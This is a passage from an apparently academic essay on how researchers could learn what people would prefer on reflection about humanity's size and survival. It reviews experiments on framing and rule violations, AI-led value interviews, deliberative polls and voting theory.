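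Ghafouri and colleagues think the ratings of the greeting contain no information about anyone's values, because a greeting gives people nothing to have a view on. The answer about Kanye West could seem fair or evasive, and they think the rater built a preference from whichever impression came to mind. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, they attributed 25 to people having no view and 14 to preferences built in this way. But they chose these cases because the ratings differed, and they had to judge for themselves whether the content could support a real preference. When people rated requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, 71 per cent of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other.

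Even so, the inconsistency could affect what a chatbot learns. When the researchers left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent raters also tended to see more harm. This may partly be due to the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these ratings would improve the trained model.

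If people build their preferences as they go, reflection cannot uncover preferences they already had, but it may still be possible to predict which ones they will build. The economist Bernheim regards "true preferences" as a fiction. He says that he may be pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite without having any overall sense of how he is doing until someone asks. But he points out that people may weigh such things in similar ways each time, and so reach roughly consistent conclusions.

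The path should matter most when a person's reasons are nearly balanced. Suppose a man has ten equally good reasons on a question, thinks of three at random, and goes with the majority. If six of the ten favour a larger humanity, he will favour it two thirds of the time. If nine of the ten favour humanity's survival, he will favour survival every time, because at most one of the three reasons he thinks of can be against it. Step 2 is therefore plausible for Nadia's choice between Small and Large, but much less so for questions where most of a person's reasons favour the same answer.

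### Opposite goals and the same behaviour

A mathematical result supports step 3. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer who knew exactly what someone would do in every situation could work out her goals without assuming anything about how rational she is.

Suppose two voters, Vera and Victor, are voting on whether to fund shelters that would help humanity survive a nuclear winter. Vera wants humanity to survive and always chooses what best serves that goal. Victor wants humanity to die out but always chooses what serves that goal worst.

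| Voter | Value of funding the shelters | Value of closing them | Rule for choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | +1 | −1 | Take the higher value | Fund |
| Victor | −1 | +1 | Take the lower value | Fund |

They will also act alike in every other situation. Interviewing them doesn't help, since speaking is a kind of behaviour too. If hiding his goal from a pollster would serve it better than admitting it, Victor will hide it.

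In general, let *R* be a person's goals, written as a value for each action in each situation, and let *p* be the way she turns goals into actions, including all her biases. Her behaviour is then *p*(*R*). Now define an opposite way of choosing, −*p*, which treats any set of goals as *p* would treat the reverse of those goals:

−*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If someone with this way of choosing also has the opposite goals, the two reversals cancel out:

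−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, because one can always suppose that the person ignores her goals when she acts.

Vera's and Victor's descriptions lead to the same predictions about votes, but to different conclusions about what the voter would prefer after correcting her errors. Vera has no errors to correct, whereas Victor would close the shelters if an adviser cured him of his anti-rationality and left his goals alone.

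### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Victor seems absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to choose Vera over him as an explanation of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that describes Vera needs only a couple of extra instructions to describe Victor, which reverse her goals and her way of choosing. The same instructions turn Victor back into Vera, so neither description can be much simpler than the other.

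Some useless explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that she has no goals and just behaves as she does. Another is that she values each action because it is the one she takes, which makes her perfectly rational whatever she does. Either explanation can be written as a program using little more than a description of her behaviour.

A believable explanation has to include much more, such as the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a participant's preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to the number. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that believable explanations are more complex than the useless ones. They prove their results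 about opposite goals and useless explanations, assuming that explanations are written in a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. One could design a strange language in which the believable explanation was the shortest.

More data would not help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes the same predictions, so no observation could change how likely one is relative to the other. Physicists could use either theory, but an adviser who wants to help a voter needs to know whether that voter is Vera or Victor.

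### The assumptions that do help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. They add that people must already share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

One useful assumption is that people usually choose what they want when they have two options and understand both. This rules out Victor. Another is that someone who regrets a choice as soon as she learns a fact probably made a mistake because she didn't know it. A third is that people are usually sincere about their goals when they have nothing to gain by lying.

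An observer may also need to know what people believe. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds that he doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Calling is rational in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could tell the two cases apart by examining how Alice reaches her decision, if they knew what each part of the process meant. In practice, an observer could also see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though this again relies on assumptions about people.

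A voter's opposition to an asteroid deflection programme is similarly hard to interpret. She may not care whether humanity survives, or she may care a great deal but fear that a hostile government would use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards a city. Asking her about a programme that nobody could misuse would help show which is true.

Step 3 is therefore true only if we assume nothing about how people's goals relate to what they do. We then couldn't know that a friend who eats toast every morning likes toast, and the sceptic presumably doesn't want to go that far. But some assumptions are much more controversial than the ones that rule out Victor. In an experiment by Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If people can't agree on what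 counts as a mistake, they may not agree on whether someone who prefers a small, happy population to a huge one is neglecting the numbers or expressing her values.

### Futures nobody has lived in

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the best-known argument for something like step 4 in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argued that some experiences teach people things they could not learn otherwise, and also change what they want. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. You can't know what it is like until you are one. All the vampires you meet recommend it, but perhaps only because becoming vampires changed their preferences. Paul thought that having a first child is similar. If she is right, you can't make such choices rationally by imagining each outcome and deciding how much you would value it.

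Living for a thousand years, or as a mind in a computer, would probably change people at least as much as having a child does. A person's present reaction to such a life may therefore be a poor guide to what she would think of it once she was living it. If she tried it and approved, we might wonder whether she had learned that the life was good or had only become easier to please.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that people can treat this kind of ignorance like any other uncertainty. Suppose Nadia thinks it equally likely that she would value life as a computer mind at 90 or at 20. The expected value of that life is 55, which she can compare with the value of her present life even though she can't imagine living as a computer mind. If she were deciding whether to have children, she could base the figures on what parents similar to her report.

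Paul worried that this approach would have people make the most personal decisions of their lives by consulting statistics about others. This is less of a problem for a decision about humanity, since nobody should make that decision by imagining only her own life. The greater difficulty is that no one has lived in the far future, so there are no statistics to consult, and Nadia's figures of 90 and 20 would be guesses.

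But many judgments about the future don't require such figures. A man can reasonably prefer not to be eaten by a shark without having experienced it. The woman who wants Welsh to survive knows what it is like to speak Welsh, and people's lives would still be mostly familiar under universal infertility. Step 4 is therefore strongest for comparisons between exotic futures. It also casts some doubt on comparisons with extinction, because a surviving humanity might eventually reach one of those futures and find it wretched.

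### Choices that hold under every framing

None of the sceptic's steps rules out partial knowledge. One way to get it is to look for choices that stay the same when the circumstances change. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a rule that, roughly, ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If she sometimes chooses each over the other, the rule leaves them unranked.

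Nadia prefers Small after seeing the chart and Large after seeing the film, so the rule does not rank them against each other. If she never chose extinction over either, however the options were presented, the rule would rank both above extinction.

The rule also never produces a circular ranking, even when a person's preferences are circular. Suppose Ruth prefers future B to A, C to B, and A to C, and takes C when all three are available. She never takes A when she could have B, or B when she could have C, so the rule ranks C above B and B above A. It leaves A and C unranked, because she takes A when C is the only other option but takes C when B is also available. The rule avoids a circular ranking for any circle of preferences, because someone offered all the options in the circle would have to take one, and the rule could not then rank any of the others above it.

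Bernheim and Rangel prove that theirs is the most informative rule of this kind that never overrules a person's choice, so it gives no way to tell which of two conflicting choices was a mistake. For example, a voter may support a tax for asteroid defence that starts next year but oppose it when she has to pay. Some people would trust her earlier judgment because she made it calmly, and others would trust the later one because she felt the cost by then.

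Its results depend on which presentations count, since each additional one can only remove rankings. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices might become almost useless as a guide if analysts counted every conceivable situation, and they allow analysts to exclude some, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. In later work, Bernheim suggests excluding choices in which people misunderstand what their options will lead to. If someone rejects the shelters because the words "nine tenths will die" make her think the shelters would kill people, her vote should not count as evidence against them. When the remaining choices still conflict, he accepts an incomplete answer. If someone would pay $3 for an object under one acceptable framing and $5 under another, we can say that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

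The rule could still be too cautious to be useful. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) tested it on 102 students who chose between payment plans and on ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Just over half of the students and all of the shoppers made choices that formed circles. Even for these people, the rule narrowed each set of options to about 1.3 on average. But payment plans and groceries are familiar, and Bouacida and Martin did not try to change people's minds by rewording the options.

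To apply the rule to preferences on reflection, we also have to assume that more reflection would not change a choice people have made under every framing so far. This assumption becomes more reasonable as people consider more framings, particularly ones designed to change their minds. But it could still be false, because everyone may be making the same mistake under every framing.

### What the extinction survey supports

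The British survey by Schubert and colleagues shows the uses and limits of this approach. In the control version, 83 per cent of participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, compared with 78 per cent in the version with a reminder about long-term consequences. Among those who gave this ranking, the reminder raised the share who judged extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 50 per cent.

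Each person saw only one version, so we can't apply the rule to any individual. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should be similar. If 17 per cent would fail to give the expected ranking without the reminder and 22 per cent would fail with it, at least 61 per cent would give the expected ranking both times.

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a method for this kind of data. In its example, a company wants permission to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission, and if they have to opt out, 65 per cent do. If switching the policy only ever moves people towards the new default, then 40 per cent would agree under either policy, 35 per cent would refuse under either, and 25 per cent follow the default. Of the people who choose consistently, about 53 per cent want to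 share their data.

If *a* is the share who give an answer without the push and *b* the share who give it with the push, then the share of consistent people who favour that answer is

*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*)

For the survey, *a* is 0.23 and *b* is 0.50. If the reminder makes no one less likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, 23 per cent would judge it uniquely bad with or without the reminder, 50 per cent would deny it either way, and 27 per cent would change their answer. Of those whose answer would not change, about 32 per cent judge extinction uniquely bad.

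These figures depend on several assumptions. The researchers asked only people who had given the expected ranking, and the reminder may have affected who gave it. If the reminder also changed people's beliefs about recovery, a changed answer is not a framing effect. Some people might also react against the reminder. With no limit on how many do, the share with consistent answers could be as low as 26 per cent, and the share who really judge extinction uniquely bad could be anything from zero to 74 per cent.

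It is also unclear which answer is closer to what the 27 per cent would say on reflection. If reflection means considering the long-term consequences, it is probably the answer they give after the reminder. But no version included a prompt to dwell on what the first catastrophe would be like for the 6.4 billion people it killed. Someone who had thought about both might agree with either group.

### Before and after deliberation

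Researchers could learn more by asking the same people before and after a reminder. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, uses a purely theoretical model to work out how much more. He assumes that a person's options differ in two ways, such as their present and long-term benefits, and that she already knows how they compare in both. A prompt then makes her pay more attention to the long term. His key assumption is that if she reverses a choice between two options, she must switch to the one that is better in the long term.

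Suppose Leah initially ranks a new hospital first, a tax rebate second and nuclear shelters third. The rebate has the greatest present benefit, followed by the hospital and then the shelters, but the order is reversed in the long term. The hospital must stay above the rebate after Leah deliberates, because she already prefers it and it is better in the long term. The shelters could stay last, rise above only the rebate, or rise above both. So we can rule out three of the six possible rankings before she deliberates.

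One more choice may reveal the rest of her ranking. If she deliberates and then picks the shelters over the hospital, she must rank the shelters first, the hospital second and the rebate third. If she moves from the hospital to the rebate, at least one of the model's assumptions is false, though the model cannot show which. Ertemel also shows that if prompts keep drawing her attention towards the long term, she will never return to an option she has abandoned while the set of options stays the same. If a person's answers went back and forth under such prompts, that would therefore be evidence for the sceptic's second step, or at least against this model of deliberation.

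The model helps explain why some judgments about extinction should be more robust than others. For someone who expects the future to be good, avoiding catastrophe is better than extinction in both the short and the long term, so paying more attention to the long term should not reverse that ranking. Her judgment about whether extinction is uniquely bad should be less robust, because it depends on how she weighs deaths now against the loss of the future. Ertemel does not say how much weight each should get. His model also excludes prompts that give people new information or change their beliefs about the consequences, and much of what we ordinarily call reflection does one or the other.

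### Whether reflective people can stand in for everyone

Researchers could also study people who have already reflected and assume that others would come to agree with them. One candidate group is people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but Schubert and colleagues found only a weak association between these scores and judging extinction uniquely bad. Suppose someone with no correct answers has a 19 per cent chance of making this judgment, and each correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.2, the figure from the American sample. Three correct answers would raise the chance only to about 29 per cent, so most people with that score would still disagree.

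A stronger association would not settle the matter either, because people who reflect more may have had different values to begin with. Goldin and Reck encountered this problem in a study of enrolment in workplace pensions. Employees who were more sensitive to the default differed from the others in how much they wanted a pension, so everyone's preferences could not be inferred directly from the choices of the consistent employees. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing people of the same age, income and education, but they must then assume that consistent and inconsistent people who are alike in these ways have the same preferences. This assumption may be reasonable for pensions, but two people of the same age and education can want very different things for humanity.

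As proxies, philosophers have the same limitation, and they also disagree among themselves. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, conducted by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of three approaches to ethics, which emphasise good consequences, duties and good character. A little over half leaned towards calling the replacement of a person's brain with a digital copy death, while just over a quarter leaned towards calling it survival. Someone who wanted to know whether people would, on reflection, accept computer minds as a continuation of humanity could therefore get either answer, depending on which philosopher they consulted.

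The philosophers' disagreement doesn't show that reflection can't lead to agreement. Some of them may have thought much harder about brain copies than others, and the survey records their conclusions but not how they reached them. Even if they had all agreed, the public might have reached another conclusion after the same amount of thought, because people who become philosophers are unusual.

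## Methods that help one person reflect

Researchers can also take someone through a procedure for reflecting and see what she prefers at the end. The simplest is to tell her to think hard, as Caviola and colleagues did in one of their population experiments. Others give her something particular to think about, such as a contradiction in her own answers, an objection she hasn't heard or an interviewer's questions. Any of these may suggest ideas to her, so researchers also need to find out whether a new answer came from her own thinking or from the procedure.

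### Showing people their own contradictions

At a 1952 symposium in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician, to make some hypothetical choices between lotteries. Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle, part of his own theory of rational choice. The table gives a standard version of the problem, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets.

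| Ticket drawn | Lottery A | Lottery B | Lottery C | Lottery D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain to make them rich, but choose D over C because D offers a much bigger prize and is almost as likely to pay. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so according to the sure-thing principle they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage thought it over, changed his answers to fit the principle, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable because certainty can matter in itself.

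Later researchers tested whether other people would do as Savage did. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people problems designed to make them break rules like this one, then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. His work suggested that people want to correct circular preferences when someone points them out. But they may have changed their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an expert. In Slovic and Tversky's *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), few people changed their minds after seeing arguments on both sides.

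Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran a similar test with 147 people, whose choices had real stakes. Hearing the case for the sure-thing principle did not make them more likely to follow it overall. The remaining violations formed a clearer pattern than before, mostly in the direction Allais had defended. If the violations had just been slips, the argument should have made them rarer. For some people, the argument may have clarified what they disagreed with.

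Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 participants, mostly students, which of six standard rules of rational choice they wanted to follow. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

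On average, about 85 per cent of participants adopted each rule, but those who adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not. Of 468 violations, participants resolved 47 per cent by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13 per cent by dropping the rule, and left 37 per cent as they were.

Pressure to be consistent could produce these revisions even if participants saw nothing wrong with their original choices. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer C to A". Only about one participant in ten adopted each opposite rule. The table shows how often participants who broke a rule they had adopted changed their choices to fit it.

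| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% of 63 violations | 14% of 42 |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| If you prefer A to B, still do so when each is mixed with the same third lottery | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any amount you name | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

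Pressure to be consistent cannot explain the first two results, since people felt the same pressure with the opposite rules and seldom changed their choices to follow them. It could explain much of the third, which concerns a rule closely related to Savage's principle. In an online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only this rule and its opposite, and participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of violations of each.

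In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data, allowing for the same people appearing in it many times. They found reliable evidence of a difference for only the first two rules in the table. They then tested the first rule on 451 new participants online. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. If the 7 per cent measures how often people change a choice merely because they have adopted a rule, about two thirds of the corrections under the first rule need some other explanation. But 78 per cent of participants had adopted the rule and 51 per cent its opposite, so at least 29 per cent had adopted both, and many of them can't have thought very hard about what they were agreeing to.

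*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, contrasts asking people to endorse a rule in advance with arguing against choices they have already made. People often revise their choices after endorsing a rule, but often stand firm when someone argues against what they chose. Each approach may add its own pressure, since people may want to live up to a rule they endorsed or defend a choice they made. However, Bayle and colleagues see no real conflict between the results for Savage's principle, because neither approach gives good evidence that people regard their violations of it as mistakes.

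Someone who keeps a choice that breaks a rule may have missed the conflict rather than rejected the rule. The last rule in the table was the most popular, adopted by 90 per cent of participants, and hardly anyone would defend choosing a lottery that is worse in every respect. Yet participants left about half of their violations of it unchanged. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated rules even when researchers point them out. Likewise, someone who still prefers a civilisation with more suffering people after being shown that this conflicts with her principles may have a reason, or may not have followed the comparison. A researcher could find out by asking her to explain the conflict in her own words.

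Researchers can also show people a conflict between their choices without mentioning any rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers described equivalent choices in different ways, showed the students where their answers disagreed, and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers were more consistent with almost all the standard rules.

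More consistent answers are not necessarily closer to what a person values. Ruth could escape her circular preferences by reversing any one of them, and each reversal would rank a different future first. It therefore matters why she chose the one she did, and whether she was influenced by its place at the top of the researcher's list.

### Collecting considered judgments

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts from what he called considered judgments, which philosophers usually supply themselves. Some now want to collect them from the public too, partly to check whether intuitions philosophers call obvious are widely shared, and partly to find judgments philosophers have missed.

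A judgment can be common without being considered. Millions of people answered the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident, but probably few of them weighed objections to their answers. A view that nearly everyone shares may get less scrutiny, because nobody has to defend it. A shared view counts for more if people have thought the question through. Experience also helps, since people have usually discussed their views on familiar matters, such as caring for a sick parent, and lived with the results. They have had less chance to do this with their views about how large humanity should be, so those judgments initially deserve less weight.

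Experts could collect people's quick answers and refine them on their behalf, but this can be unfair to those people. Suppose Omar says that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. A philosopher might object that a long series of small steps leads from one death to a vast number of mild headaches, where each step replaces a harm with a slightly milder one for many more people and seems to make things worse. If she discards Omar's judgment for this reason, he never gets to reply. He might have changed his mind, or explained which step he rejects and why.

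An ethical theorist would reject some people's considered views. For example, a man might think for weeks and conclude that only his own nation's survival matters. The theorist could reject this conclusion because it conflicts with the equal standing of all people, but a researcher who wants to know what the man prefers on reflection has to record it.

Surveys could reach far more people than long interviews. One proposed survey would measure how people weigh suffering against flourishing. It would ask them to imagine a new world in which 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in a utopia, and to say how many people would have to live in the utopia for the world to be worth creating. Respondents would answer perhaps 30 such questions about different kinds of suffering and happiness.

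Many of the numbers would be guesses, so the researchers would look mainly at how each person's numbers ranked against everyone else's. If someone gave higher numbers than most people on both the first 15 questions and the other 15, she would seem to have a fairly general attitude to suffering. But she might just tend to give large numbers, so the survey could also fix the utopia at a million people and ask for the largest number of sufferers she would accept. A person who is especially averse to suffering should give high numbers on the original questions and a low number on this one.

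*Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, an excerpt from a 2019 fellowship application, proposes showing detailed descriptions of possible futures to large representative samples in several countries. Its author thinks people recoil from simple descriptions that maximise one thing they value and leave out the rest. Nadia's grey tower block is an example. The survey would also vary the wording, information and arguments people received, partly to find out how fragile their preferences are.

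The author raises two doubts about the idea. The real future may be so unfamiliar that preferences among today's scenarios have no bearing on it. People's intuitions may also suit the present world but mislead them about a very different one. More detailed descriptions would not remove either doubt, and they could add another problem, because a gifted writer can make almost any future attractive. To check for this, researchers could ask several writers to describe the same future and see whether people's rankings depend on who wrote the description.

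### Interviews conducted by AI

A survey can't ask follow-up questions that fit each person's answers, and skilled interviewers are expensive. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a chatbot do the interviewing. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and collect rubbish among its neighbours' orchards, and judged whether its behaviour was respectful. The interview had four steps:

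1. The participant saw several very different examples, and said whether each was respectful and why.
2. The chatbot guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider.
3. She said whether those features mattered to her. If her idea of respect had changed, she could go back and revise her first answers.
4. The chatbot picked a new example whose answer it was least sure of, and asked her about it.

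The interview took 16 minutes on average. Each participant then judged 50 examples alone, and the researchers tested how well an AI model could predict her judgments from the transcript. It scored 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version that used the examples she had explained but not the reflective conversation. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In the second study, nine participants considered dilemmas from the Moral Machine, and the model scored 65 per cent with the conversation and 53 per cent without it. A simple statistical model did better on these dilemmas, at 79 per cent, but it needed 30 answers from each person.

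These gains could have come from the chatbot drawing out values people already had or from it changing those values, because participants judged the 50 examples after the interview. There is some evidence that it changed them. A third of the participants in the first study went back to revise their answers, and several later said the chatbot's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues regard this as people refining their views, and they may be right, since a good question from a friend can do the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have participants judge some examples before the interview, and have the chatbot suggest different features to different people at random. If people tended to adopt whichever features it suggested, its suggestions would be shaping their values.

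Moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, also uses a chatbot to interview people. The chatbot asks how an AI should respond to someone in a difficult situation, such as a girl considering an abortion, and what the participant would pay attention to when making such a choice. It then summarises the participant's answer as a value. Participants also read about people who moved from one value to another, and say whether those people became wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. This is encouraging, but people may also feel well represented by a flattering summary of something they had never thought.

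*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the case for asking about values instead of preferences. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and her choices look the same either way. The researchers want models of value that record why people care about something. These would help distinguish a change of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from one that results from pressure or manipulation.

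In one example from Edelman and colleagues, an AI assistant works out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. An interviewer could similarly find that someone who says she wants humanity to last a million years really wants its knowledge to survive. But "vitality and joy" sounds so appealing that many people might accept it as a description of what they meant even if they had meant something else. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

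### Whether the person approves later

One way to judge a change of mind is to ask the person about it later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include this in a mathematical framework for AI systems that influence what people want. Let *T* be the date of the later assessment, and let *D* measure how dissatisfied the person then is with everything that has happened, judged by her preferences at *T*. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

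*D* ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the most dissatisfaction we are willing to tolerate. This would rule out an interviewer who talks someone into a view that she regrets a month later.

Later approval is weak evidence by itself, since brainwashing could produce it too. It also depends on when people are asked, because someone might be pleased after a week and regretful after a year. Kanwal and Tran therefore also require that the system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, or change their preferences too much or too quickly compared with what would have happened otherwise.

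To illustrate the last condition, suppose people like Nadia rate their support for Large from 0 to 100. Over three weeks of interviews, their average ratings are 40, 55 and 60. A similar group that only reads about the two futures gives average ratings of 35, 40 and 45. The gaps between the groups are 5, 15 and 15 points, or 35 in total. If we allow a total of 40 points but no more than 10 in any week, the interviews fail because they moved people too fast in the second and third weeks.

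Such a limit could also block good reflection. If Nadia's group learned an important fact in the second week, we might want a gap of 15 points. The choice of comparison also matters, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right one in education. They don't specify the limits or how to measure dissatisfaction, and they haven't tested the framework on people, so the framework is a proposal for what researchers should measure.

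### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol illustrates how parts of these methods could be combined, but no one has tested it. It is meant to find out how large and how long-lived one person, Elena, would want humanity to be on reflection, which here means after she has understood the options, answered the main objections and seen any conflicts in her own answers. She considers four futures, and in all of them everyone is equally happy and has enough space.

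| People alive at any time | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Future A | Future B |
| 10 billion | Future C | Future D |

Futures B and C contain the same total number of years lived.

1. *First answers.* Elena ranks the futures and explains why. She also says how long a humanity of 1 billion would have to last to be as good as Future C. A few days later she answers again with different wording, which shows how much her answers vary before anyone tries to help.
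2. *Facts.* She sees the futures as a chart and reads about ordinary days in each. She then explains the totals back to the researcher.
3. *Interview.* A person or a chatbot asks for her reasons without suggesting any, and then offers four summaries of them. Two are accurate and two are decoys. Elena knows in advance that some will be wrong.
4. *Objections.* She hears the best arguments for and against a larger humanity and a longer one, in random order, and replies to each.
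5. *Conflicts.* She sees any conflicting answers side by side. She can change either one or leave both.
6. *Delay.* After a month, an interviewer who hasn't seen her answers gives her new examples. Only then does she look at her earlier answers and say which she stands by.

A few hundred other people should go through the same steps, because nobody can observe what Elena would have said if she had heard the arguments in another order.

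| What the researcher checks | A sign of reflection | A sign of suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of her reasons | She corrects the decoys | She accepts the decoys as readily as the accurate ones |
| Objections | She answers them in her own words | She repeats the interviewer's phrases |
| New examples after a month | She applies her reasons to them | She remembers her answer but can't extend it |
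| Order of arguments, across the group | People reach similar views in either order | People favour whichever side they heard last |

Suppose Elena first ranks C above B because more people would be alive in C. But she also says that a humanity of 1 billion would need to last only 20,000 years to be as good as C, and that longer is always better. Since B lasts 100,000 years, these answers imply that B is better than C. When she sees the conflict, she decides she prefers B, because a long history gives people time to build on what earlier generations learned.

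A month later, the new interviewer asks her to compare 2 billion people for 50,000 years with 10 billion for 10,000 years. The totals are equal again, so her reason favours the first. If she chooses it and gives that reason without prompting, she has probably made the view her own. If she chooses the second and can't say why, her earlier change of mind may have been little more than a way to end the conflict. Keeping the same answer for a month isn't enough to show that the view is her own, since people can hold on to a view that someone talked them into.

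The protocol may settle only some of Elena's preferences. She might choose the longer future under every wording and with both interviewers, but switch between A and C, which differ only in how many people are alive at once. The researcher should then record that she prefers a longer future and has no settled preference about population size.

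## Methods for groups, and whether people would come to agree

Elena does most of her reflecting alone. If several hundred people did the same, they might settle on conflicting preferences, and a government would still have to choose one policy for everyone. Researchers have therefore also had people reflect in groups, where they can hear an objection from somebody who believes it. But people in groups may also change their minds to please each other.

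### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known method, the deliberative poll. It usually has five steps:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public, as in an ordinary poll.
2. They invite these people to a weekend event and send them a briefing with arguments for and against each option.
3. Participants discuss the options in small groups, which the researchers assign at random. Moderators try to make sure that everyone takes part and nobody dominates, without steering the group towards any option or towards agreement.
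4. The groups put questions to panels of experts or policymakers who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questions again.

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. On 26 of the proposals, many Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes. By the end, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The ratings of a control group of 844 people hardly changed, which suggests that the parties would not have moved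 closer without the event.

Ten months later, most of the movement had disappeared, and participants no longer showed a clear overall change in their policy views compared with the control group. Yet a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The organisers think the weekend made people more politically engaged, and that this lasted longer than their new opinions.

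Either the participants' views on the Sunday or their views the following July could be what they prefer on reflection. On the Sunday, they had just heard the arguments on each side. By July, they had been through months of a bitter election campaign, so their return to earlier views needn't mean that they had found a flaw in the new ones. The Sunday answers are better evidence if the standard is having the competing arguments fresh in mind, while the July answers are better if it is a view that a person can keep in ordinary life.

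### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation might help a group choose even if its members still want different things. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal, whose majority preferences ran in a circle, discuss the options and come to see the choice as being about how much humanity should change. Staying on Earth is at one end, living as minds in computers is at the other, and settling other planets is in between.

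Cal still wants computers most, but he now ranks settling second, because it is closer to what he wants than staying is. Ben and Cal therefore prefer settling to staying, and Ann and Ben prefer settling to computers. Settling wins in whatever order the votes are held, although all three voters still have different favourites.

Their rankings are now *single-peaked*, which means the options can be placed in a line so that each person likes them less and less going left or right from their favourite. When an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival. Against a rival to its right, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone whose favourite is further left, who together are more than half of the voters. The same reasoning works for a rival to its left.

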